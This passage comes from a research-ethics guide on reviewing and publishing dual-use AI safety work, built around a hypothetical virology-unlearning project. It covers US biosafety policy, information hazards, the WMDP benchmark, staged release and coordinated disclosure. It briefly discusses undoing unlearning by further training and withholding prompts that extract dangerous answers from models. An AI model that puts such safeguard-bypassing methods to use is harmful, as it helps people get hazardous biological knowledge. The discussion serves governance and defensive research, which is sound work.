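- telling journal publishers about the research before submitting a manuscript, and other ways of managing what information gets out.

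The policy's definition adds that the plan is not a way to allow dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research "or potential DGOF research". This seems to conflict with the rest of the policy, which allows potentially dangerous research after review. The wording may just be imprecise, and guidance from the funding agencies could clarify it.

Much of this system was still being set up in early October 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities had until mid-January 2027 to form their own review entities. Work that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already paused was to stay paused until the agency set its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

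NIH (2026) has also proposed a broader biosafety policy, open for comment until 19 October, under which institutional biosafety committees would review more than genetic engineering. But the policy would apply to research "in laboratory settings involving known or potential biohazards", so a team that works only on computers would still have nothing to submit.

### Research done only on computers

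Both policies deal separately with in silico research, or biology done on a computer. The 2024 policy encouraged universities to review such work, whoever funded it, if it could lead to a model that directly enabled someone to design a new biological agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. In these voluntary reviews, reviewers were to consider whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, how to share its results and datasets.

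The 2026 policy has no equivalent. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are countries, foreign institutions and foreign individuals that the government regards as a threat, and the 2025 order gives China as an example. The ordinary rules apply to any proposal to make a dangerous agent that a computer designed.

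A group of officials will monitor how AI and biology are converging rather than review projects. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding. The group could recommend rules later, but nobody has to show it a paper before publication.

If review waits until someone wants to build the agent, it could miss that person, who may not be applying for a federal grant. There is still a reasonable argument for waiting, because a design on a computer can't infect anybody, and many designs would fail in a laboratory, as critics pointed out about MegaSyn's molecules. However, the government seems to accept that information can be harmful by itself, since its definition of significant negative consequences includes an "information hazard". The policy covers such a hazard only when it comes from research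 with a biological agent.

### The unlearning project under both policies

The hypothetical team would not have needed a review under either policy. It handles no biological agent, so it doesn't meet the first condition for Category 1, and its work doesn't create a pathogen. The voluntary passage on computational research doesn't fit very well either. That passage was about models, but the team's edited model is worse at biology than the original, and the hazard is in the list of papers instead.

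A university could still have chosen to review the project. The 2024 policy invited institutions to extend their review to research in which other fields converge with biology, and earlier policies left them similar discretion, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department. But someone at the university would have had to know about the project, and a biosafety office doesn't normally review unlearning papers from the computer science department.

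The two policies diverge when the details of the project change:

| Version of the project | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The team removes knowledge of viruses and releases its list of papers | No compulsory review; the university may choose to review it | No compulsory review |
| The same, but a co-author does part of the work in a country of concern | As above | No federal funding, if the project counts as life sciences research |
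| The team reverses its aim and trains a model to design dangerous viruses | The government encourages the university to review it | No compulsory review |
| A laboratory plans to build one of those viruses | Full review, if it meets the conditions for either category | No federal funding if this is dangerous gain-of-function research; national review if it only might be |

The second row depends on the 2026 policy's definition of life sciences research, which covers research in any discipline "pertaining to the study or use of living organisms, viruses, or their products". A project that studies what information a language model can provide about viruses might or might not qualify. If it does, a harmless version would lose its funding for including a colleague in a country the policy restricts, while a dangerous version by a team based entirely in the US would not.

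### Could DURC criteria work for language models?

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who work at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, want to extend the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to language models. They start from a definition that a US National Research Council committee proposed in 2004. The committee was writing about biology, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that nothing in the definition's wording excludes information technology.

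One proposed definition limits dual-use technology to technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, so that it doesn't include everything people can misuse. A kitchen knife can be a murder weapon, for example, but it would be odd to hold the manufacturer responsible. The proposal counts language models as dual-use because they are cheap to copy, serve many purposes and imitate people well.

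Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply to the objection that pathogens exist in nature and language models don't. They note that the bird flu viruses that caused alarm were altered ones, which didn't exist in nature either. This seems right, since a hazard's origin matters much less than what it can do.

They then reword for language models seven outcomes that a US biosecurity board used in 2007 to identify DURC. Enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent becomes persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Disrupting immunity becomes outpacing countermeasures such as fact-checking and watermarks (hidden signals that show a machine wrote a text). Altering the range of hosts a pathogen can infect becomes widening the range of people who can afford to misuse a model.

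The paper concludes that powerful generative AI research should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC) but should not be banned. It recommends testing models for deliberate abuse, having independent people try to make them misbehave, and publishing the results with the model. It also recommends better training data, watermarks, and rules for sharing responsibility among everyone from the people who choose the data to the final user. It cautions against filtering so much that the models' language becomes sterile.

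The rewording makes the criteria less selective. In biology, the outcomes describe what a particular experiment does to a particular agent, so most experiments don't meet them. The reworded versions mostly describe what language models in general can do. The invented unlearning project would meet them because it uses a language model, and so would a project on translating recipes. A committee that applied these criteria would have to examine every project that uses a language model, or find another way to choose which ones to examine.

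A committee could fix this by asking whether the project restores an ability that a developer had removed, makes a safeguard easier to remove, or gathers hazardous information that was previously scattered. The recipe project does none of these. The unlearning project does the last because of its list, so the committee could spend its time on the list.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

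**Language models have no agreed equivalent to biology's list of agents.** Under the 2024 policy, a researcher could look up a virus and usually find out in a minute whether it was covered. The lack of a list for AI is a weaker objection than it was, because the US has now given up its list for biology too. A list of hazardous topics precise enough to sort machine learning papers would also start to resemble the one that the invented team is worried about releasing, whereas the name of a pathogen reveals little.

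Grinbaum and Adomaitis treat the ease of copying language models as a reason to bring them under DURC, since even an individual can now replicate a capable one. But easy copying also weakens the controls. The 2024 policy told institutions to keep track of the biological agents they made and destroy them when they were no longer needed. A team can't do that with a model file that strangers have downloaded, and an annual check on the risk mitigation plan would be of little use by then.

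A published method in biology can't be recalled either, which is why a DURC plan covers communication. But someone who reads a paper about a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to make it, while someone who downloads a model's parameters already has the model. In AI research, preventing misuse therefore depends more on the decision about release, and the review has to come before that decision.

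The methods are general. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) cite Lin's 2016 argument that information technology isn't dual-use in the way physics, chemistry and biology are, because communication and information have no specific use and do no direct harm. They also cite a 2015 study in which 11 percent of senior editors at engineering and technology journals had come across dual-use questions in submitted papers. General methods evidently do raise such questions sometimes, though not many editors had encountered them.

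The phrase "no, or only minor, modification" in the DURC definition offers a partial way to separate direct misuses from remote ones. Changing the sign of a steering vector is a minor modification, and so is replacing one forget set with another. Training a general method on an entirely new task with new data might not be. A committee could use this distinction to set aside remote misuses without treating a method as harmless just because it is general.

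A review that used the 2024 definition would not catch research that could be used for censorship, because censorship doesn't obviously threaten anything the definition protects. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention censorship and surveillance among the misuses of language models. But reviewing research for its political effects would raise the same fear of biased committees that people cite to defend the limits on IRBs.

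Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that DURC review works largely through government funding, while private companies pay for most development of generative AI. Regulators in one country also have little power over developers in another. These limits make it much harder to govern the companies, but they matter less for the invented team, which works at a university and may well want a federal grant. If DURC review were extended to AI, it might therefore apply mainly to academics who are trying to make models safer, and miss the companies that make them more capable.

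Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit to other difficulties. Strict rules could make it harder to share models and data, and small or unknown research groups would find it hardest to comply. US guidelines for biology asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across 14 categories of damage, which biologists could hardly put into practice. And the benefits of a language model are difficult to weigh against its risks because the model has no specific purpose. (A safety method usually does have one, so this last difficulty should be smaller for the unlearning project.)

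The fallback argument for calling language model research "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) is that the label would have symbolic and political value, because it would show that society takes the technology seriously. That may have been a good reason in 2023, but politicians no longer need much persuading that AI matters. A review committee also needs criteria that some proposals fail, which a symbolic label doesn't provide.

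### Committees in Germany and the UK

Germany has separate bodies for this kind of review, called Committees for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research (KEFs). A progress report from DFG, the country's main research funding organisation, describes them as instruments of self-regulation in science. The subject isn't limited to pathogens, since the report also covers a public event on brain-computer interfaces. Unlike a US biosafety committee, a KEF would have a reason to look at the unlearning project, because its remit depends on whether research is relevant to security, even if the research involves no human participants or viruses.

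Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that research ethics committees should examine the dual-use implications of AI research much as they examine medical research, but through a process designed for AI. He also recommends assessing risks early and using checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they start. Pre-registration could help prevent misuse as well as dubious statistics. If the invented team had to write down in advance what it intended to release, it might notice the risk posed by the list of papers before compiling it.

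Ordinary ethics committees may need help before they can review research for misuse of its results. In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* found that traditional research governance often doesn't address the ethical and societal risks of AI and data science. The institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was writing about companies as well as universities.

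One remedy is to practise on imaginary proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote six about AI and data science for committee members, students and funders to discuss. Experts at a workshop found them useful for training, but this doesn't show whether a committee that has worked through them gets better at spotting misuse in a real proposal.

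A report on ethics committees and AI, funded by the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, also recommends that universities bring in reviewers from more disciplines, train them, and pay them for their time, according to Times Higher Education. It suggests that researchers could write a statement of their work's potential good and bad effects on society before submitting it to a journal or conference. Paying reviewers is important because someone reviewing the unlearning project would have to understand both the method and the virology, and people with that expertise are busy.

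*A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, a 2021 book chapter, objects to leaving this review to ethics committees alone. It argues that responsibility for approving and conducting such research lies partly elsewhere in the research system, because almost any research could have harmful uses and those uses are hard to predict. Sharing responsibility is sensible as long as each of the other parties knows which part is theirs. In the Linux case, the conference and the university's IRB both looked at the study, and neither stopped it.

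### Export controls

Both US policies leave export controls in force, but those controls define "dual use" differently. The Export Administration Regulations, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote them, apply the term to items with both civil and "terrorism and military or weapons of mass destruction" applications. The 2024 policy warned against using its own definition to decide which export rules apply.

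A machine unlearning team could easily confuse review for dual use research of concern (DURC) with export control. A biosafety officer's finding that the project is not DURC doesn't settle whether the team may send unpublished code or its list of papers to a colleague abroad. The team should ask whoever handles export controls at the university, preferably before sending the files.

### Researchers with no committee

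Suppose the unlearning project belongs to one person working at home on savings, or to a non-profit with three employees. Neither has an IRB or a biosafety committee. Both US policies would count either one as a "research institution" if it did life sciences research, because the definition includes a sole proprietorship and any other legal entity that does such research. But the compulsory parts of the policies apply to those who receive or seek federal money.

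In 2024 and again in 2026, the government "strongly encouraged" everyone else to set up similar oversight. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that do high-risk work without equivalent procedures may find it harder to get federal funding and contracts later. That might influence a non-profit that hopes to apply for a grant next year, but it won't influence someone who never intends to apply.

An IRE needs five members, but the non-profit has only three staff. The 2024 policy allows outside committees, which suggests that a small group could ask a nearby university's biosafety committee to review its plans, or pay a commercial committee to do so. However, a committee that usually reviews work with viruses might not know how to assess model weights. Failing that, the group could ask a virologist and a security researcher to read the plan before work starts and put their concerns in writing.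 They could only advise, because the project has no grant that could be withdrawn.

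## How should a team decide what to publish, restrict or withhold?

The hypothetical team should decide separately about its paper, code, list of hazardous papers, edited model and test prompts, because they differ greatly in what they offer someone who wants to misuse them. A single decision for the whole project could lead it to release the dangerous list because the code is harmless, or to withhold the harmless code because the list is dangerous.

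The team has five main options for each artefact:

| Option | Cost in reproducibility | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | Nothing |
| Delayed release | Other researchers have to wait | Misuse before a fix or warning arrives |
| Gated release | Only approved people can check the work, and someone has to handle their applications | Casual misuse, until an approved user leaks a copy |
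| Redaction | Others can check only what remains | Use of the missing details, unless readers can work them out |
| Withholding | Nobody outside the team can check that part | Direct use of the artefact, unless someone steals or rebuilds it |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who these people are depends on what the team publishes. A new insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it. Code matters most to less skilled people, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model.

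A team can usually publish the paper itself in full, because readers need the method and results to judge the team's claims. Readers lose almost nothing if the team redacts a few sample answers about viruses. Delaying publication makes sense if the paper describes a weakness that somebody is about to fix. Restricting access to a paper or withholding it is a last resort, partly because other teams may then repeat the same hazardous experiment.

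Withholding the unlearning code would prevent very little harm and could seriously hinder other researchers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested their own unlearning method with a retain-term weight of 5,000 for one model and 7 for another, values that nobody would guess. Delaying the code's release or restricting access to it has no obvious benefit either. The team might redact the script that searches for hazardous papers, because anyone who ran it could rebuild the list.

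The list needs the most caution. Delaying its release achieves little, because it will probably be just as useful to an attacker next year. If the team withholds it, other researchers can't tell whether the method works in general or whether the team chose papers that were easy to forget. Gated release would let some of them check. The team could also publish a redacted description, with the number of papers in each broad field and the complete set of ordinary biology papers.

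Releasing the edited model's weights in full adds little risk while the original is public. If the original were private, the team could delay release while outsiders try to restore the removed knowledge, or give only those testers access. The team can't really redact a weights file as it could black out lines in a document, although unlearning is an attempt at something similar. If the team withholds the weights, outsiders must trust its scores or repeat the training.

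Ordinary test prompts should be public, because small changes in wording can change a model's score. But anyone can paste in a prompt that reliably extracts dangerous answers, so for those prompts the team can publish only the general type of attack and its success rate, and share the exact wording with the developer and approved researchers. The team could perhaps release the wording publicly after a fix. If it withheld the wording from everyone, the developer couldn't test a fix.

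### Information that is already public

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Of the many types it lists, three matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent information, even if it is already public.

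The list of papers is mainly an attention hazard. Every paper on it is in a library, but so are millions of others, and an attacker "faces a vast search task" in deciding where to start. The hypothetical team has done part of that search, so publishing its selection would help an attacker even though the papers themselves were already public.

Redaction works better against data hazards than idea hazards. The MegaSyn researchers left details out of their article, but a reader needs only one sentence to learn that a toxicity penalty can be turned into a reward. If the idea itself is dangerous, the team has to decide whether to mention it at all.

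Conspicuous secrecy can attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a team announces that it is withholding the twelve most dangerous papers on a named virus, it tells attackers which virus to look up. It would do better to say that it restricts its source list, without ranking the papers.

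Bostrom doesn't try to weigh information hazards against the benefits of information, and almost any useful safety finding would count as an information hazard, so a team can't use the label alone to decide whether to withhold a finding.

### How the WMDP team built a public benchmark

Li and colleagues had a harder problem than the invented team, because they wanted to publish a test of hazardous knowledge without publishing the knowledge itself. Companies' own tests were mostly private, so outside researchers had no common way to measure whether unlearning worked. Their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version described in March 2024 had 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry.

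The researchers began with threat models, which are descriptions of the stages an attacker would go through. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need:

- Precursors come earlier on the same path. For example, research that makes known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones.
- Neighbours are on a similar topic but less sensitive.
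- Components are parts of a larger whole, such as one element of a cyberweapon.

Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers, but Li and colleagues left some areas of dual-use biology out of the public benchmark because they decided they couldn't safely name them. They also limited what they included about releasing pandemic pathogens. Both decisions make sense as responses to an attention hazard.

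At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns were, two more experts judged whether each question was sensitive. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with US export controls.

The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that safer questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, at least in biology, although the comparison covered only two models.

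Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark, their code and their models publicly, and researchers are still using them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on WMDP's questions and uses its document collections as the forget set. The paper's models include Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues also used. Researchers can therefore compare methods invented years apart, which they couldn't do if each team kept its own questions secret.

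The papers behind a benchmark's questions may deserve more protection than the questions themselves. WMDP's biology forget set includes the papers behind its questions, so it is the closest real counterpart to the invented team's list. Li and colleagues describe experts checking individual questions, but someone who finds each question harmless hasn't necessarily considered what a person could learn from all the source papers together. Requiring registration, as was done for the hazardous documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, suits such a collection better than an open download.

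### Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

In 2019, researchers who published text-generating models often justified doing so with an argument from computer security. They said that attackers would build such models anyway, and that defenders needed to study them to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument often holds for software flaws, but that AI researchers can't assume it holds for their own work.

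One framework compares what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. Attackers gain less if they would have had the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain more if they didn't already know about the problem and people are available to work on it. They also need an effective solution and a practical way to get it to everyone at risk.

Software flaws do well on this test because a company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and customers' computers install it automatically. Locks do badly because their flaws are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, one building at a time.

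Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be more like the locks, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising their colleagues by voice, and a company that wanted to detect fakes might have to monitor everyone's calls.

Even a published detector can help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, used a detector to screen out the articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the team trained the detector on many of them. An attacker with free access to a detector could screen propaganda the same way before publishing it.

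Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out benefits unrelated to misuse, such as scientific progress, so a team could agree that publishing a paper would make misuse worse and still have good reason to publish it.

The argument seems weaker for research on flaws in a company's own chatbot. The developer is the defender, and it can retrain the model or add a filter on its servers. Every customer gets the change at once, so the fix is much more like a software patch than a new set of locks.

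### Weights that nobody can recall

Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies more strongly to model weights, because defenders can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. If someone finds a weakness in an open-weight model, the developer can fix the next version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

Publishing such a weakness can still help developers who haven't released their models yet. Li and colleagues, for example, reported that further training undid their own unlearning method. Attackers probably learned little from this, since further training is an obvious thing to try, but a developer relying on unlearning to make a release safe could learn much more.

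A team that withholds model weights can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are released. This is a good reason to wait if the team expects to learn something in the meantime. Otherwise, waiting only postpones the same decision, so the team should write down what it is waiting to find out and when it will decide.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it for fake news and impersonation. It released the smallest of four versions in February, a larger one in May, and the rest within nine months of the first. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers and looked for misuse. It found little, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), but that may be because the delay helped or because the model was never very dangerous. Two master's students at Brown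 University built their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

A developer that stages a release also chooses who gets early access, and testers may worry about losing that access if they publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board could choose the testers instead. A small university team could get some of the same benefit by asking another department to choose them.

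Any plan to delay the release of a model's weights or restrict access to them should account for a possible leak. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it released the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If an early leak would be a disaster, the team shouldn't send the weights to a long list of testers.

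### The most optimistic team decides for everyone

Several teams may hold similar artefacts without knowing about one another. Suppose four teams have each compiled a list of hazardous papers, and all four want what is best for the public. They estimate the net value of publishing at −1.9, −1.2, −0.6 and +0.3, where a negative number means net harm. The average is −0.85, but the fourth team publishes its list, and the other three cannot undo it.

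Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each team's estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A team wrongly publishes if it overestimates by more than 1, which has the probability:

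p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

Here Φ(1) is the probability that the error is below 1. If N teams decide independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is about 16 percent for one team, 50 percent for four and 82 percent for ten. It rises because the highest estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth when there are more teams. This happens even though no team in the model is reckless or selfish and their estimates are right on average.

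Talking to the other teams might help, but a team may not know who they are, and it may have to reveal the hazard to discuss it. Each team could also publish only if its estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true value also varies, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two teams and 1 for four.

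If the four teams above used a threshold of 1, the chance of harmful publication would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If publishing were beneficial, with a true value of +1, the same threshold would lower the chance that at least one team published only from nearly 100 percent to about 94 percent. Extra caution does little to prevent worthwhile publication in this example because only one team needs to publish.

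Real teams are less independent than the ones in the model because they read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. This makes a lone optimist less likely, but it also makes agreement among teams less reassuring.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends people who act without general consent and points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. This objection is serious when the publication is an unpopular idea, which other people can argue with and reject, but it is less persuasive for a list of hazardous papers, because rejecting the list doesn't stop anyone from using it.

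A team may reason that its decision makes no difference because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every team thinks this way, each has an excuse to publish first. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and ask researchers which decision they would want the whole field to make.

They would also exclude the argument that a publication adds only a little to existing work. This exclusion seems too strict for a second copy of a file anyone can download, which has almost no marginal uplift. It makes more sense for a series of papers that each add a small piece, because every author could truthfully claim to have contributed very little.

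### Measuring marginal uplift

Teams usually guess at marginal uplift, but researchers can measure it by giving some people a tool and comparing them with similar people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants chose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a chatbot.

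The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). The observed marginal uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few successes.

Other results were somewhat more favourable to the chatbots. Among chatbot users, 68.8 percent succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3 percent of the others, though chance could explain the gap. Chatbot users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

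The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 percent on the core sequence. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against an enormous effect but weak evidence of no effect.

Hong and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence about today's chatbots than about those of mid-2025. Most participants had probably finished much of their work before GPT-5 became available on day 28. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong reagents, and may be connected to specialised biology tools. People have also had another year to learn how to use chatbots. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

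The trial may also have been easier than a real attack, because the laboratory was already fully equipped and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the researchers used models without safety classifiers, so the results don't depend on classifiers blocking questions.

The invented team can't run an eight-week trial for every artefact, but it could ask a biologist who hasn't seen the list to spend a supervised afternoon rebuilding part of it with a search engine and a current chatbot. If the biologist finds nearly all the important papers, the list probably adds little uplift. If they find only a third, the team has a reason to restrict access to the list. The team should ask its IRB before running this test, because the biologist may count as a human subject.

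Hong and colleagues had separate reviews for risks to participants and risks of misuse. An IRB approved the trial. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board, which isn't ideal for independence, but the board assessed risks that the IRB was not supposed to consider.

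### Telling the developer first

A team that finds a weakness in someone else's model can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the party that can fix the weakness before telling the public. In its *Code of Ethics*, NeurIPS asks authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

The team first has to work out who can fix the problem. If a chatbot runs on a company's servers, that company can fix it. For an open-weight model, the team might also need to tell the businesses that host copies, because they can add their own filters. If the same weakness affects several companies' models, telling only one gives the others no time to prepare before the paper comes out.

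The team's report to the developer should contain enough detail to reproduce the problem, including the exact prompts if necessary, and should go through a secure channel. The team should also propose a publication date at the start. Without one, a company that wants to avoid bad publicity can keep saying it is still working on a fix.

Software researchers often wait about a month for a developer to fix a flaw before they publish it. Fixing a model may take longer, because retraining it can weaken its safeguards elsewhere or make it refuse harmless questions, and the developer has to check for both. If there is still no fix by the planned publication date, the team can publish the general finding and its success rate but keep withholding the working prompts. Users then know not to rely on the safeguard, and attackers don't get a ready-made method.

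Following the owner's procedures is a sensible default, but it gives the owner a lot of control. If a company's terms forbid researchers from ever publishing, the team should get legal advice before agreeing to them. Keeping a serious flaw secret indefinitely may protect the company's reputation more than its users.

USENIX lets authors disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public while their paper is under review. Authors can also request an embargo if their paper is accepted in the first round for its 2027 symposium. Final versions are due on 14 January 2027, and an embargo would delay publication until 11 August, giving a developer almost seven more months to fix the vulnerability.

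### When open-science rules require release

Other researchers can't check a result if the authors withhold everything behind it, so conferences also press authors to share. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks for safeguards on high-risk models and enough information to reproduce the results. It accepts various combinations of code, data, weights and descriptions of the computing resources, which makes it easier to meet both requirements. The hypothetical team could release its code and ordinary biology papers while restricting access to the hazardous ones.

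The open-science policy for the 2027 USENIX symposium is more specific. Authors should make their artefacts public when the paper is accepted, but the policy allows for some that can't be public because of licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk, or harm to study subjects". USENIX doesn't define adversarial risk, so the team should use its open-science appendix to describe who might misuse the list and what they would gain, rather than just calling it sensitive.

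A team that is excused from publishing an artefact may still have to show it to reviewers. USENIX wants authors to submit even restricted artefacts if at all possible. It keeps them confidential, and only the committee members assigned to the paper can see them. This is a reasonable compromise, since someone outside the team can check the work without the artefacts becoming public. For artefacts that can be public, acceptance depends on the authors releasing them, and a separate committee checks that they are available.

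The arrangement is a problem for very hazardous material because the team couldn't tell if someone else had downloaded the list. USENIX requires anonymous links with no tracking, to keep authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. Authors may leave out an artefact that they can't submit, but the examples USENIX gives are legal constraints and non-disclosure agreements. The team should therefore ask the chairs before the deadline whether it can submit a redacted list, or let one reviewer inspect the full list under supervision through an intermediary who knows neither side's work.

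## What should the ethics statement say?

The invented team can truthfully write in its ethics statement that it uses public data and no human subjects, but it can't conclude from this that its work raises no ethical concerns. The team has also compiled a list of papers on dangerous viruses, written code that a censor could use, and edited a model that people may trust too much.

A stakeholder analysis would have revealed all three problems. It lists everyone the research or its publication may affect, with the harms, benefits and precautions for each. USENIX's 2026 guidelines describe the parts of such an analysis and link to two sample statements, one for a cryptography paper and one for a machine learning paper. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) focus on identifying the stakeholders, using four papers from their own lab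 as examples.

Davis and colleagues recommend looking for stakeholders at least twice, when a team sets its goals and again when it chooses its methods. When the invented team decides to remove virology knowledge from a model, it might think of the public, attackers and biologists. It would think of someone stealing its collection of hazardous papers only after deciding to gather them for this purpose. If it waits to look for stakeholders until its own paper is finished, it will already have built the collection.

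### Who may the work affect?

Davis and colleagues define a stakeholder as any person, group or institution that can affect a piece of work or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders take part in the research or interact with it, and indirect ones only experience its consequences. These labels are hard to apply consistently. The guide's general list puts attackers among the indirect stakeholders, but three of its four examples treat them as direct. A team can ignore the labels as long as it also considers the indirect stakeholders, because the direct stakeholders in the invented project are little more than the team itself.

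The team's analysis might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research team | A publication | Suspicion or blame if someone misuses the work | Tell the university about the project before starting |
| Authors of the listed papers | None | The list labels their work as hazardous | Restrict the list |
| People with ordinary biology questions | None | The edited model gives them worse answers | Report its scores on each area of biology |
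| Developers who adopt the method | A cheap safeguard | They rely on it too much | Publish the cheapest way the team found to undo it |
| Attackers | The list saves them time | They get less help from the model | Restrict the list |
| People living under censorship | None | Their government uses the code to hide facts | None that works once the code is public |
| The public | Fewer attacks, if the safeguard works | More attacks, if the list leaks | Encrypt the list and limit who can open it |

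The project is meant to give attackers less help, so the team doesn't have to protect them from that outcome. Davis and colleagues note that security research may harm some stakeholders by design.

Researchers whose papers are listed are easy to overlook because they contributed only work they had already published. The maintainers of borrowed code are in a similar position in one of the guide's examples, ZTD-Java, a tool that limits the damage from flaws in code that programmers borrow from others. Davis and colleagues point out that these maintainers could face reputational and legal risks because the study examined their code's flaws.

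In the same example, the guide lists the legal and reputational risks to the research team if someone sets ZTD-Java up wrongly or it causes errors. It leaves out the companies that installed the tool and their customers, who could lose much more. This omission isn't a mistake, since Davis and colleagues weren't attempting a full ethics review, but an unlearning team that used the example as a template might worry about its own reputation and forget the people relying on its safeguard.

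### Which principles apply?

USENIX suggests considering each stakeholder in light of the four principles of the Menlo Report, the 2012 guide that the IEEE committee used to judge the Linux study. Three of the principles come from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document on which the US rules on human subjects are based, and the Menlo Report added the fourth. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it, but security researchers still use it.

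**Respect for persons** means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to make them. In a study with participants, this mostly means informed consent. The unlearning team can't ask the whole public to consent to its list, but it can tell people who download the edited model which subjects it removed. A student who gets a strange answer about viruses would then know to look elsewhere.

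**Beneficence** means weighing likely harms against likely benefits, then trying to reduce the harms and increase the benefits. The team has to do this for the people its work affects, not only for itself or its field.

**Justice** concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. If unlearning prevents an outbreak, everyone benefits. The burden falls mainly on biologists who relied on the free model, and those at poor institutions may be unable to pay for a different one.

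**Respect for law and public interest** means checking what the law requires, being open about methods and results, and taking responsibility for them. For example, the invented team would have to check the licences of the papers it copied. Openness favours publishing the list, but beneficence probably favours restricting it.

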